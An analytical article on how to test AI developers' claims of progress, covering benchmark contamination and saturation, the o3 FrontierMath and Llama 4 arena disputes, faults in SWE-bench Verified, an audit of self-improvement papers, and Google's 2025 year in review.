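# How AI developers' claims about a year's progress are evaluated

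## What a year-end claim asserts and how it can be tested

AI companies and their leaders regularly describe what their products and research achieved over one or more years. On 1 December 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an audience in Las Vegas that the rate of change had been "astonishing" (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). The chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had asked him at the AWS annual conference what 2027 would bring. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives a fuller account in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：下一代AI模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物”* (2026). Altman noted that ChatGPT had come out almost exactly four years earlier, and said that how fast the field had moved since then had surprised even him.

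As it stands, only Altman's state of mind could make this remark true or false. Testing anything more would require a scale for measuring the change, a period, and some record of what Altman had expected. A partial record exists. According to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), Altman posted three predictions on the day ChatGPT came out: assistants that talk with people, then tools that carry out tasks for them, and finally systems that discover new knowledge. Anyone can check whether these arrived in that order, but the predictions had no dates, so they can't show that the changes came sooner than Altman had expected.

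A retrospective claim is a developer's statement about what it or the field achieved over a past period, usually a year. The loosest form is a remark on stage. Developers also make these claims in annual reviews (such as Google's for 2025), essays by their leaders (such as Altman's "Reflections"), and investor filings (such as the share prospectus of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models). Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, which gives a company a reason to check its figures that it doesn't have when its chief executive describes the year on stage.

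### Five kinds of assertion

A retrospective claim may assert any of the following:

1. The company released something.
2. A model can do something.
3. People use it.
4. It has an effect, for instance on how long a job takes.
5. Progress is faster than before.

Something close to each of these came up around the time of Altman's appearance in Las Vegas. The same day, OpenAI (2026) announced in a post that eligible AWS customers could now use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing security flaws. This is a claim of release, which a customer can check by logging in. It doesn't show how good the model is, since companies also release weak products.

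According to 凤凰网, Altman also called GPT-6 Cyber the strongest cybersecurity model in the world. Testing this claim about capability requires giving the model and its rivals the same work under the same conditions. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer separates them. If they all score 97% or 98%, for example, the remaining differences may come from luck or faulty questions. A benchmark can also be contaminated, which means that its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer it would otherwise have had to work out, and its score comes out too high.

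Evaluators can guard against contamination by keeping the questions secret. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a method for building evaluations in which they publish their standards but not their test sets, because developers could otherwise train for the particular prompts. However, this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions.

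Even a clean score covers only the benchmark's own tasks, which may not be the ones users care about. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. They compared each developer's published scores with how well its models met the needs of the customers whom the benchmark fitted best. Keeping a benchmark's contents private narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The gap results partly from the simulation's design, and they present the finding as a hypothesis to test on real markets.

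How widely a model is used depends partly on its price, how easily it fits into existing software, and whether it comes free with a phone, so a mediocre model may have more users than a strong one. When OpenAI wrote in its post that its models were growing faster than any other provider's on Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses rent AI models, it was therefore giving evidence about demand on one platform.

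Evidence that people use AI tools also does not show that the tools have an effect. A programmer may accept a thousand lines of AI-written code a week and still finish no sooner, if checking the code takes up the hours saved. Altman said that start-ups were already finishing, in a short time, work that would have taken years a few years ago. Showing this would require comparing those firms with similar firms that lacked the tools, or estimating in some other way what those firms would have done without them.

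The last step, from an effect to faster progress, fails because an effect can be large without having grown. For example, a tool might have saved each of its users an hour a day last year and still save them an hour a day this year.

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) uses the term "claim drift" for sliding from a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one that it doesn't. Li proposes printing the stronger, unsupported claim beside every result as a "non-claim". If a program passes its tests, for example, the supported claim is that it meets the stated constraints, and the non-claim is that the system that wrote it can do empirical science in general. The paper is a conceptual proposal and doesn't measure how common claim drift is.

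### Six criteria

Whichever of the five things a developer asserts, the same six questions help in judging the evidence.

A claim can be tested only if it is precise enough to be false. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" when the company released it in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). No test result could contradict that description. A test could refute a claim such as "It solves half the problems that the previous model failed", provided the speaker said which problems.

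The measure should also be chosen before anyone knows the result. OpenAI had set itself the goal of building an "AI research intern", and in September 2026 Altman said that the company had reached it (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). Because OpenAI had named the goal beforehand, it could not pick one afterwards that it happened to have met, though a goal set early can still be vague. A company that chooses its measure afterwards can present a lucky result as progress in its annual review. If it runs twenty independent tests on a model that has not improved, and each test has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a large gain by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

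A claim's baseline is the earlier model, period or human performance against which the speaker measures the advance. OpenAI gives none in its sentence about Bedrock, where its models had been available for less than six months and had started with no customers. A newcomer that goes from 10 customers to 1,000 has grown a hundredfold, while an established rival that goes from 50,000 to 60,000 has grown by a fifth but gained about ten times as many customers. Which of them "grew faster" depends on whether growth is measured as a percentage or in customers added, and OpenAI doesn't specify which it means.

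It matters who did the measuring, what access they had and what interest they had in the result. Altman was speaking as a business partner. AWS listed him as a speaker in its chief executive's keynote, alongside executives of the insurer Allianz and the delivery company DoorDash, and announced an expanded partnership with his company that day. His remark may still be right, but the partnership is a reason to want figures. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", any more than a firm can audit its own accounts. Several of them work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations, so they too have an interest in the conclusion. Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Dave and colleagues point out that some take payment from the developers they evaluate, or sell them services. Independent evidence therefore means evidence gathered or checked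 by people whom the developer does not employ or direct, with any funding or access terms stated. But the people with the least connection to a company often have the least access to what it does.

One way to test a claim is to ask what the speaker left out. For example, published case reports describe how GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, helped scientists. Li notes that the reports openly present the cases as curated, not as a systematic sample. Ten such successes establish that the model can help, but to judge how often it does, a reader would need to know whether the scientists tried twelve times or ten thousand. Charts can also leave out results. To model how companies report, Dave and colleagues ran a simulation in which a developer's published score could rise but never fall.

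The remaining step is to consider what else could explain the result. The start-ups that Altman mentioned may have had more money than their predecessors, cheaper computing or a less ambitious product. With test scores, another common explanation is extra attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, it will score about 30% with one try per problem and about 83% with five independent tries, when one success is enough. A developer that allowed one try last year and five this year could therefore report that increase with no change in the model.

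### Pace and acceleration

Pace is the amount of progress per unit of time on a stated scale. Acceleration is an increase in pace. Showing it requires comparing the pace in at least two periods, which takes at least three measurements.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 100 | 114 | 128 |
| Points gained | – | 14 | 14 |
| Error rate on a test | 40% | 20% | 10% |
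| Percentage points gained | – | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing a ten-step job | 0.6% | 11% | 35% |

The index rises by a steady 14 points a year, so it reaches a record every year and the company can truthfully announce its most capable model ever. If the third figure had been 120, it would still have been a record, even though progress that year would have slowed by more than half.

The error rate halves each year, which is a constant pace if measured in halvings. In percentage points, the yearly improvement fell from 20 to 10, so progress slowed. The bottom row applies the same error rates to a ten-step job in which every step has to go right. Here the yearly gain grows from about 10 points to about 24, and progress seems to accelerate. Because all three descriptions are correct, anyone who says that progress is speeding up has to name the scale. It also helps to know whether they chose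 it before or after seeing the numbers.

Reports of Altman's remark conflated fast progress with accelerating progress, though progress can be fast without speeding up. The wire story in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) opens by saying that Altman called the pace astonishing and predicted that the "acceleration" would continue through 2027.

OpenAI had figures that bear on acceleration. In late November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measure of model quality. OpenAI calls the measure perplexity; it reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. 凤凰网 gives the values as 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 and 0.73 for an unreleased OpenAI model. Between 2022 and the end of 2025 the measure fell by less than 0.10 in total, or roughly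 0.03 a year. In 2026 it fell by at least another 0.13, counting only released models. By this measure, progress accelerated sharply in 2026.

It is less clear how strong this evidence is. OpenAI chose the measure and applied it to its own models. Standard perplexity cannot go below 1, so the company must be using a rescaled version, and a drop of 0.01 near the bottom of that scale need not represent the same improvement as one near the top. The score fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but by less than 0.02 between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, even though models improved a great deal at mathematics and programming in those years. Either the measure misses much of what changed, or very small drops can reflect large improvements. In both cases, it would be rash to conclude from the steep drop in 2026 that progress in what models can do sped up by the same amount.

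### An audit of self-improvement claims

Researchers have begun to count how often claims about AI come with the evidence they need. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) does this for recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system can change itself in ways that make it better at making further changes. The researchers searched a preprint server for the phrase and close variants and found 173 papers, most only weeks old. Of these, 114 reported the outcome of running an improvement loop, and 90 of the 114 described their own system as self-improving. The percentages below are for those 90.

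The audit is based on the distinction between claims that the final system is better and claims about the process that produced it. A claim about the process may be that it yields gains round after round, that it would do so again if restarted, or that it is itself getting better at producing gains. Chen and colleagues identified the experiment that would support each claim, then looked for that experiment in the full text.

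| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that nobody used to select changes or settings | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over the rounds | Such tests at successive rounds or checkpoints | 27 of the 45 that make the claim (60%) |
| The process works repeatedly | Two or more complete reruns, each tested | 20 of 90 (22%) |
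| The improvement procedure itself got better | The old and the new procedure, run from identical starting points on the same budget | 4 of the 26 that make the claim (15%) |

The first row's figure is much higher on a looser standard. If we include studies that only partly separate test tasks from development tasks, or don't specify whether they do, 90% test the product beyond the tasks used in development. The looser standard inflates the last row even more. Of the 26 studies that claim a better procedure, 23 report some related comparison, but most of these comparisons test something else.

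Testing on tasks that nobody used for selection matters because choosing changes by noisy scores can produce an apparent gain when nothing has improved. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps a change whenever its score, which includes random noise, beats the best so far. Counting the starting score as the first, the second has a one-in-two chance of being the highest yet, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on, so the expected number of accepted "improvements" is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. If the noise follows a bell curve, the reported gain averages two and a half times the noise's standard deviation. The true gain is zero, and a fresh test would on average show none if its grader's errors were unrelated to the original noise.

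Identical starting points also matter because some systems are easier to improve than others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that both score zero. Any improvement procedure adds 0.1 to system A and 0.8 to system B. Someone who sees an earlier procedure applied to A and a later one applied to B will find a difference of 0.7 and credit the later procedure, though the two are equally good. Testing both procedures on the same system avoids this mistake. One of the four studies that did this made two copies of a released system and improved one with the original procedure and the other with the updated one. The original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated procedure added 7.2.

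A still stronger claim is that the gains in the procedure grow over time, which is close to what people mean when they say that AI is speeding up its own development. Testing it would take a series of these same-start comparisons. Chen and colleagues explicitly rule out using accelerating development scores as a substitute.

Their audit counts which experiments a paper reports, so a study that omits one may still be right. They disclose that the count may be inaccurate because an AI assistant did the first reading of every paper. When a person independently coded a random sample of 30, the two disagreed on 177 items, and a third reader who did not know who had assigned which codes sided with the person on 174 of them. In the corrected sample, only 45% of the studies that call their systems self-improving tested them on tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% in the full count, and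 14% reran the process, compared with 22%. More than half presented their work as covering a wider range of settings than they had tested.

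## OpenAI's FrontierMath score and Meta's arena ranking

Developers usually support a claim about capability with a score, which applies to one version of a model tested under one set of conditions. OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score in December 2024, and Meta announced a leaderboard rating in April 2025. In both cases, the model tested differed from the one that customers received.

### o3 on FrontierMath

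On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The research institute Epoch AI had introduced FrontierMath a month earlier. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A program can check every answer, which is often a whole number, so a model gets credit for a correct answer even if its reasoning was unsound.

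Epoch ran its own test after OpenAI released o3 to the public, and published the results on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. o3 scored about 10%, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

One possible cause is that the model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3 on its own reasoning puzzles, said that the public o3 "is a different model", tuned for chat and product use, and that the released versions were all smaller than the one it had tested (reported in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*). OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed.

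Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have used more computing per answer or a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and sets its limits. Epoch's scaffold lets a model write and run Python code, but cuts it off after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In November 2025 Epoch raised that limit tenfold because newer models increasingly reached it. Extra attempts also help. When Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard problems, each run solved six, and together they solved eight (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

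The two tests also used different sets of problems. Epoch thinks OpenAI may have used an early set of 180, while Epoch used a later set of 290. A score of 25% on the early set is about 45 problems. If the later set contained all 180, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new problems would still score 15.5%, so the choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap.

Epoch took no part in OpenAI's test and can't say how much each cause contributed. To find out, someone would have to run both versions of o3 on the same problems with the same budgets. One hint is that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score as well as the 25% that most people remembered, and BusinessGhana reports that this lower score matched Epoch's.

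### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of FrontierMath. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test.

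Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* conceded that many contributors had not known who was paying. It also confirmed that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, and said Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This held-out set did not yet exist when OpenAI announced its 25% score, so Epoch could not vouch for the figure.

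OpenAI and Epoch had an understanding that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. But a developer with access to a test can benefit without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI had the same access throughout, so access doesn't explain why the released o3 did worse than the December version.

Epoch has since checked later models for signs of contamination. In 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally hard problems, and kept 48 of them private. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (50%), according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model that had memorized answers would have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro, the next record holder, also did better on the unseen Tier 4 problems, with 55% against 25%. On the easier Tiers 1–3 it did somewhat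 worse on the held-out problems, with 42% against 52% (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Epoch did not find either difference statistically significant. These results don't test o3 itself, but they are evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI's mathematics scores come from leaked answers.

### How the arena turns votes into ratings

Meta's claim was about popularity with users. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Its operator, then called LMArena, is now called Arena.

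Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong. The arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B. On the arena's scale, leaving ties aside, it is

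$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The arena's software looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A is rated 100 points above model B, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, so voters would still prefer B in more than a third of contests. A's chance would be 76% with a 200-point gap and 91% with a 400-point gap.

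The arena can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B 64% of the time, and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. This works only if the votes on each model are a fair sample of how it performs, and whether they are became the main dispute about the arena.

### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised one of them, Maverick, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", according to launch text reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. (Elo is an older chess rating system whose name people still use for arena scores.) That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. But Meta had optimized the high-scoring version for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got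 a different one.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters, and promised to rate the released version as well. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on the site. The score of 1417 was therefore accurate for the experimental version but wasn't evidence about the product Meta was releasing.

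### The dispute over private testing

Meta had also privately tested many other versions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected records of about two million arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. By sampling contests on the site from January to March 2025, they found 27 unannounced Meta models in the main arena shortly before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. A provider could test such variants at once and withhold the scores of those that did badly.

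Every rating is partly luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. A company that publishes only its best score will therefore, on average, publish one that is too high. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper is inconsistent about its size. In one passage, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50.

They also tried it on the real arena by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the operator. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

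Many of these researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the study grew out of their impression that the arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

LMArena disputed much of the paper in *Our response*. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that they had not based this assumption on arena data. It estimated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It argued that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena also denied favoring large companies, and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025.

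A rough calculation gives a figure between the two sides' estimates. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points in each direction. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. That is enough to turn an even contest into a predicted 53% win rate. Luck alone would therefore not produce a gain of 100 points, which would require variants that voters really did like better. LMArena argues that a benchmark is meant to help a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the company then releases that model, but Meta released a different one.

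The two sides also disagreed less than it seemed about the share of contests that went to models anyone can download. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct figure was 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues count two groups separately, giving 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the trained weights. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

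Arena votes and prompts are also useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the result doesn't directly measure how people would vote. It does show that a model can get much better at arena-style questions without getting much better at other tasks.

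LMArena made one concession that would have affected Meta. It said that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". The team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to the interview as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was starting his own company and was critical of Meta in general, so he was not a neutral witness. However, his account agrees with Meta's own launch text on the arena score. It also suggests that Meta chose a favorable version for other benchmarks, which would make the whole row of scores misleading, since no single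 model had earned all of them.

### Faults in the tests themselves

The o3 and Llama 4 disputes were about how companies used benchmarks, but by 2026 people were also finding serious faults in the benchmarks themselves. One such benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and which became a standard measure of programming ability. It has 500 tasks from public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it can't see.

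OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. For example, some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the task description, and others checked for fixes that weren't requested.

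That is about 82 faulty tasks. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce details of some original solutions, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. Faulty tests lowered scores and contamination raised them, so nobody could tell how much of a new record was progress. Epoch also labels the benchmark as flawed on its site.

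In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, leaving 41 private ones. Scores rose for all models, while their order stayed similar (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)).

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
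| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | 1 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| June 2026 (corrected version) | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 (corrected version) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The last row is from OpenAI's own results in *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others are from tests by Epoch AI. The 2% score for xAI's Grok 4 may be too low, because connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and Epoch generally marked those wrong.

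The corrections explain only part of the leap in the middle of 2026. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro had solved all 12 problems that Epoch later corrected, on top of the 15 it was credited with, it would have scored at most 27 out of 41 on the new version, or 66%. The evidence for the rise also doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI, since Epoch itself had measured 88% for a rival's model three months earlier. In September Epoch also found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks generally (Epoch AI, *AI in math*). With only one private problem left unsolved, Tier 4 is saturated.

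*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a harder test from Epoch, made up of 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026, from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so guessing a numerical answer earns no credit. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

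Test conditions still matter as much as they did for o3. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra also gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran the model in its own software and changed two settings to match real use more closely. Buntz (2026) reported in the magazine R&D World that the model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard software. The 37-point difference is more than twice the gap that caused the argument over o3. A representative of the foundation still called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, so both scores support the claim that Astra was ahead, though by different margins.

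OpenAI's 25% for o3 was about two and a half times what Epoch could get from the model people could use in April 2025. Yet Epoch later measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, even before it corrected errors that had lowered scores. OpenAI had overstated what its customers would get from o3, but it was right that models were becoming much better at this kind of mathematics. No later result has similarly supported Maverick's second place in the arena ranking, and critics widely called Llama 4 a flop from the start.

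## Google's review of 2025, checked claim by claim

A launch announcement usually rests on one or two claims that others can test, but an annual review contains dozens, and may include both careful measurements and counts that nobody outside the company can check. Google published *Google's year in review: 8 areas with research breakthroughs in 2025* on 23 December 2025. A copy held by Longterm Wiki credits it to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist; Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind; and James Manyika, a senior vice president whose responsibilities include research.

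The eight areas are AI models, products, creative tools, science and mathematics, computing and robotics, global challenges such as floods and disease, safety, and work with outside organizations. Most sections have a few paragraphs of claims followed by lists of articles under "Learn more".

Much of the review's wording is too vague to be proved wrong. The three executives wrote that in 2025 AI "began to really think, act and explore the world alongside us", and that it was turning from a tool into a "utility". "Breakthrough" or its plural appears ten times, counting the title, but the running text contains only one benchmark score for a model.

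Five days earlier, Matias (2025), the head of the company's Google Research division, had published the division's own review, *Google Research 2025*. It described many of the same projects but more often gave the conditions behind a result. For example, Dean, Hassabis and Manyika mentioned the Quantum Echoes algorithm as progress towards practical quantum computing. Matias added that a leading supercomputer running the best conventional method would be 13,000 times slower. The company-wide review listed an article about AMIE, a medical AI system, by title only. Matias reported that AMIE managed illnesses at least as well as primary care physicians in simulated consultations with actors playing the patients.

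Matias also went further than the evidence in places. He wrote that users "can be confident" that products such as the Gemini app give answers grounded in world knowledge. A table just below that passage lists results from FACTS, a set of factuality tests that Google Research released with Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle. Gemini 3 Pro came first of 15 models with a score of 68.8. This supports calling it the most factual model on Google's test, but it lost almost a third of the available points, so its answers still need checking. Matias also wrote that Google's cycle from research to products was "accelerating", but he didn't give its length in any year.

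### A sample of the claims

The table sorts nine claims from the company-wide review by the kinds of assertion described earlier.

| Claim | Kind of assertion | Who measured it | Outside evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro topped the LMArena leaderboard | Capability | LMArena, from visitors' votes | The ranking itself | Evidence of popularity; date and margin missing |
| Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% on MathArena Apex | Capability | Not stated | A score-collecting site lists 23.44% | Supported, but on only 12 problems |
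| Gemini 3 Flash surpasses Gemini 2.5 Pro | Capability | Google | Partial: an academic group looked into Google's Flash scores | Plausible on benchmarks; "quality" is undefined |
| Over 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold | Use | Google; method not stated | A study of citations | Wide use confirmed, exact count not |
| Flood forecasts cover over two billion people | Release | Google | None cited | Shows availability, not use or benefit |
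| WeatherNext 2 makes forecasts 8 times faster | Capability | Google | None cited | Can't be tested as worded, because it has no baseline |
| Google designed its Ironwood chip using AlphaChip | Use | Google | None on Ironwood; critics dispute the method's merits | Doesn't show that AlphaChip improved the chip |
| A Gemma model helped discover a potential cancer-therapy pathway | Effect | Google and Yale University | None cited | Supports a laboratory lead, not a treatment |
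| Gemini 3 is Google's "most secure model yet" | Capability | Google | None cited | Can't be judged from the review |

None of the nine claims is clearly false. The usual problem is that a reader could easily take a claim to mean more than Google has shown.

### Scores for the Gemini models

The votes behind LMArena's ratings come from outside Google. But LMArena runs several leaderboards, and Google didn't specify which one Gemini 3 Pro had topped, when, or by how much. The margin matters because a model 10 points ahead of the runner-up wins only about 51% of their contests. Like Meta, Google had privately tested models in the arena earlier that year. If it did so again before launching Gemini 3, a rating from votes cast after the release would be better evidence than the launch-day rating.

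The Apex score is the most precise claim about a model in the review. Apex is a set of problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, assembled by MathArena, an evaluation project run mainly from the university ETH Zurich. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), MathArena gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and the Chinese model GLM 4.5 four attempts each at the candidate problems, and kept only the twelve that all four models failed every time.

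The benchmark has 12 problems, so each is worth 8.3 percentage points. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025*, a page that collects scores, lists 23.44% for Gemini 3 Pro. That matches 45 correct answers in 192 attempts, which would be 16 attempts at each problem. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck within each problem, but the score still depends on only 12 problems. The page lists 13.54% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Gemini's lead of about ten points is therefore equivalent to little more than one problem.

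The way MathArena chose the problems also makes the older models look worse than they were. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each try would fail all four tries about 66% of the time, and the problem could then enter Apex as one the model supposedly can't solve. The four models used to select the problems therefore score close to zero by design, so comparing Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor on Apex would exaggerate a real improvement.

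Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "set a new standard for frontier models in mathematics", and it was right that the model's 23.4% on MathArena Apex was a record. But the result shows only that the model did better than its rivals on a few unusually hard competition questions, which required short answers rather than proofs. The problems had been public for months before Gemini 3 came out in November, so contamination is possible, although there's no particular sign of it. By May 2026, Wizwand listed scores of 60.94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.21% for GPT-5.5, so models had largely mastered the test within about six months of Google's record. MathArena has since retired Apex along with its other competition tests, citing saturation and contamination concerns.

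Google did name a baseline for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, writing that it surpassed Gemini 2.5 Pro "at a fraction of the price" and responded faster. According to the review, Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash in December. If the comparison is right, the performance of what had been Google's best model became available in a cheaper one within nine months. Few other passages in the review let a reader infer anything about the pace of progress.

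When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested Flash, it scored well below Google's published results and sometimes failed easy problems while solving harder ones. The phrase "think step by step" in MathArena's prompt had led the model to stop reasoning too early, and its scores improved significantly once they removed the phrase. An outside result that is lower than a developer's may therefore be the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in the required format. Marking those answers wrong would have made the older model look weaker and the step up to Flash look larger, so MathArena asked the model to reformat its answer.

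None of this tests "quality" in general, which was the word Google used. Google also called Flash the most performant model "for its size", but outsiders can't check this claim because Google doesn't publish the sizes of its Gemini models.

### Counting researchers and people in flood zones

AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape by experiment can take years. According to the review, over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used AlphaFold, including over 1 million users in low- and middle-income countries.

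Hassabis and Manyika were more specific in an article for Fortune (2026), where they gave the same figure for researchers who had used the AlphaFold Protein Database since the system's success five years earlier. The database is a free collection of more than 200 million predicted structures. Someone who looks up one protein there has used AlphaFold's output, but has not necessarily run the system or relied on it in a study. Because the count is a five-year total, it also doesn't show how much use grew in 2025. In January 2026, Business Today's *James Manyika Tells How AI Is Compressing Centuries Of Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave a different figure of over 3.5 million.

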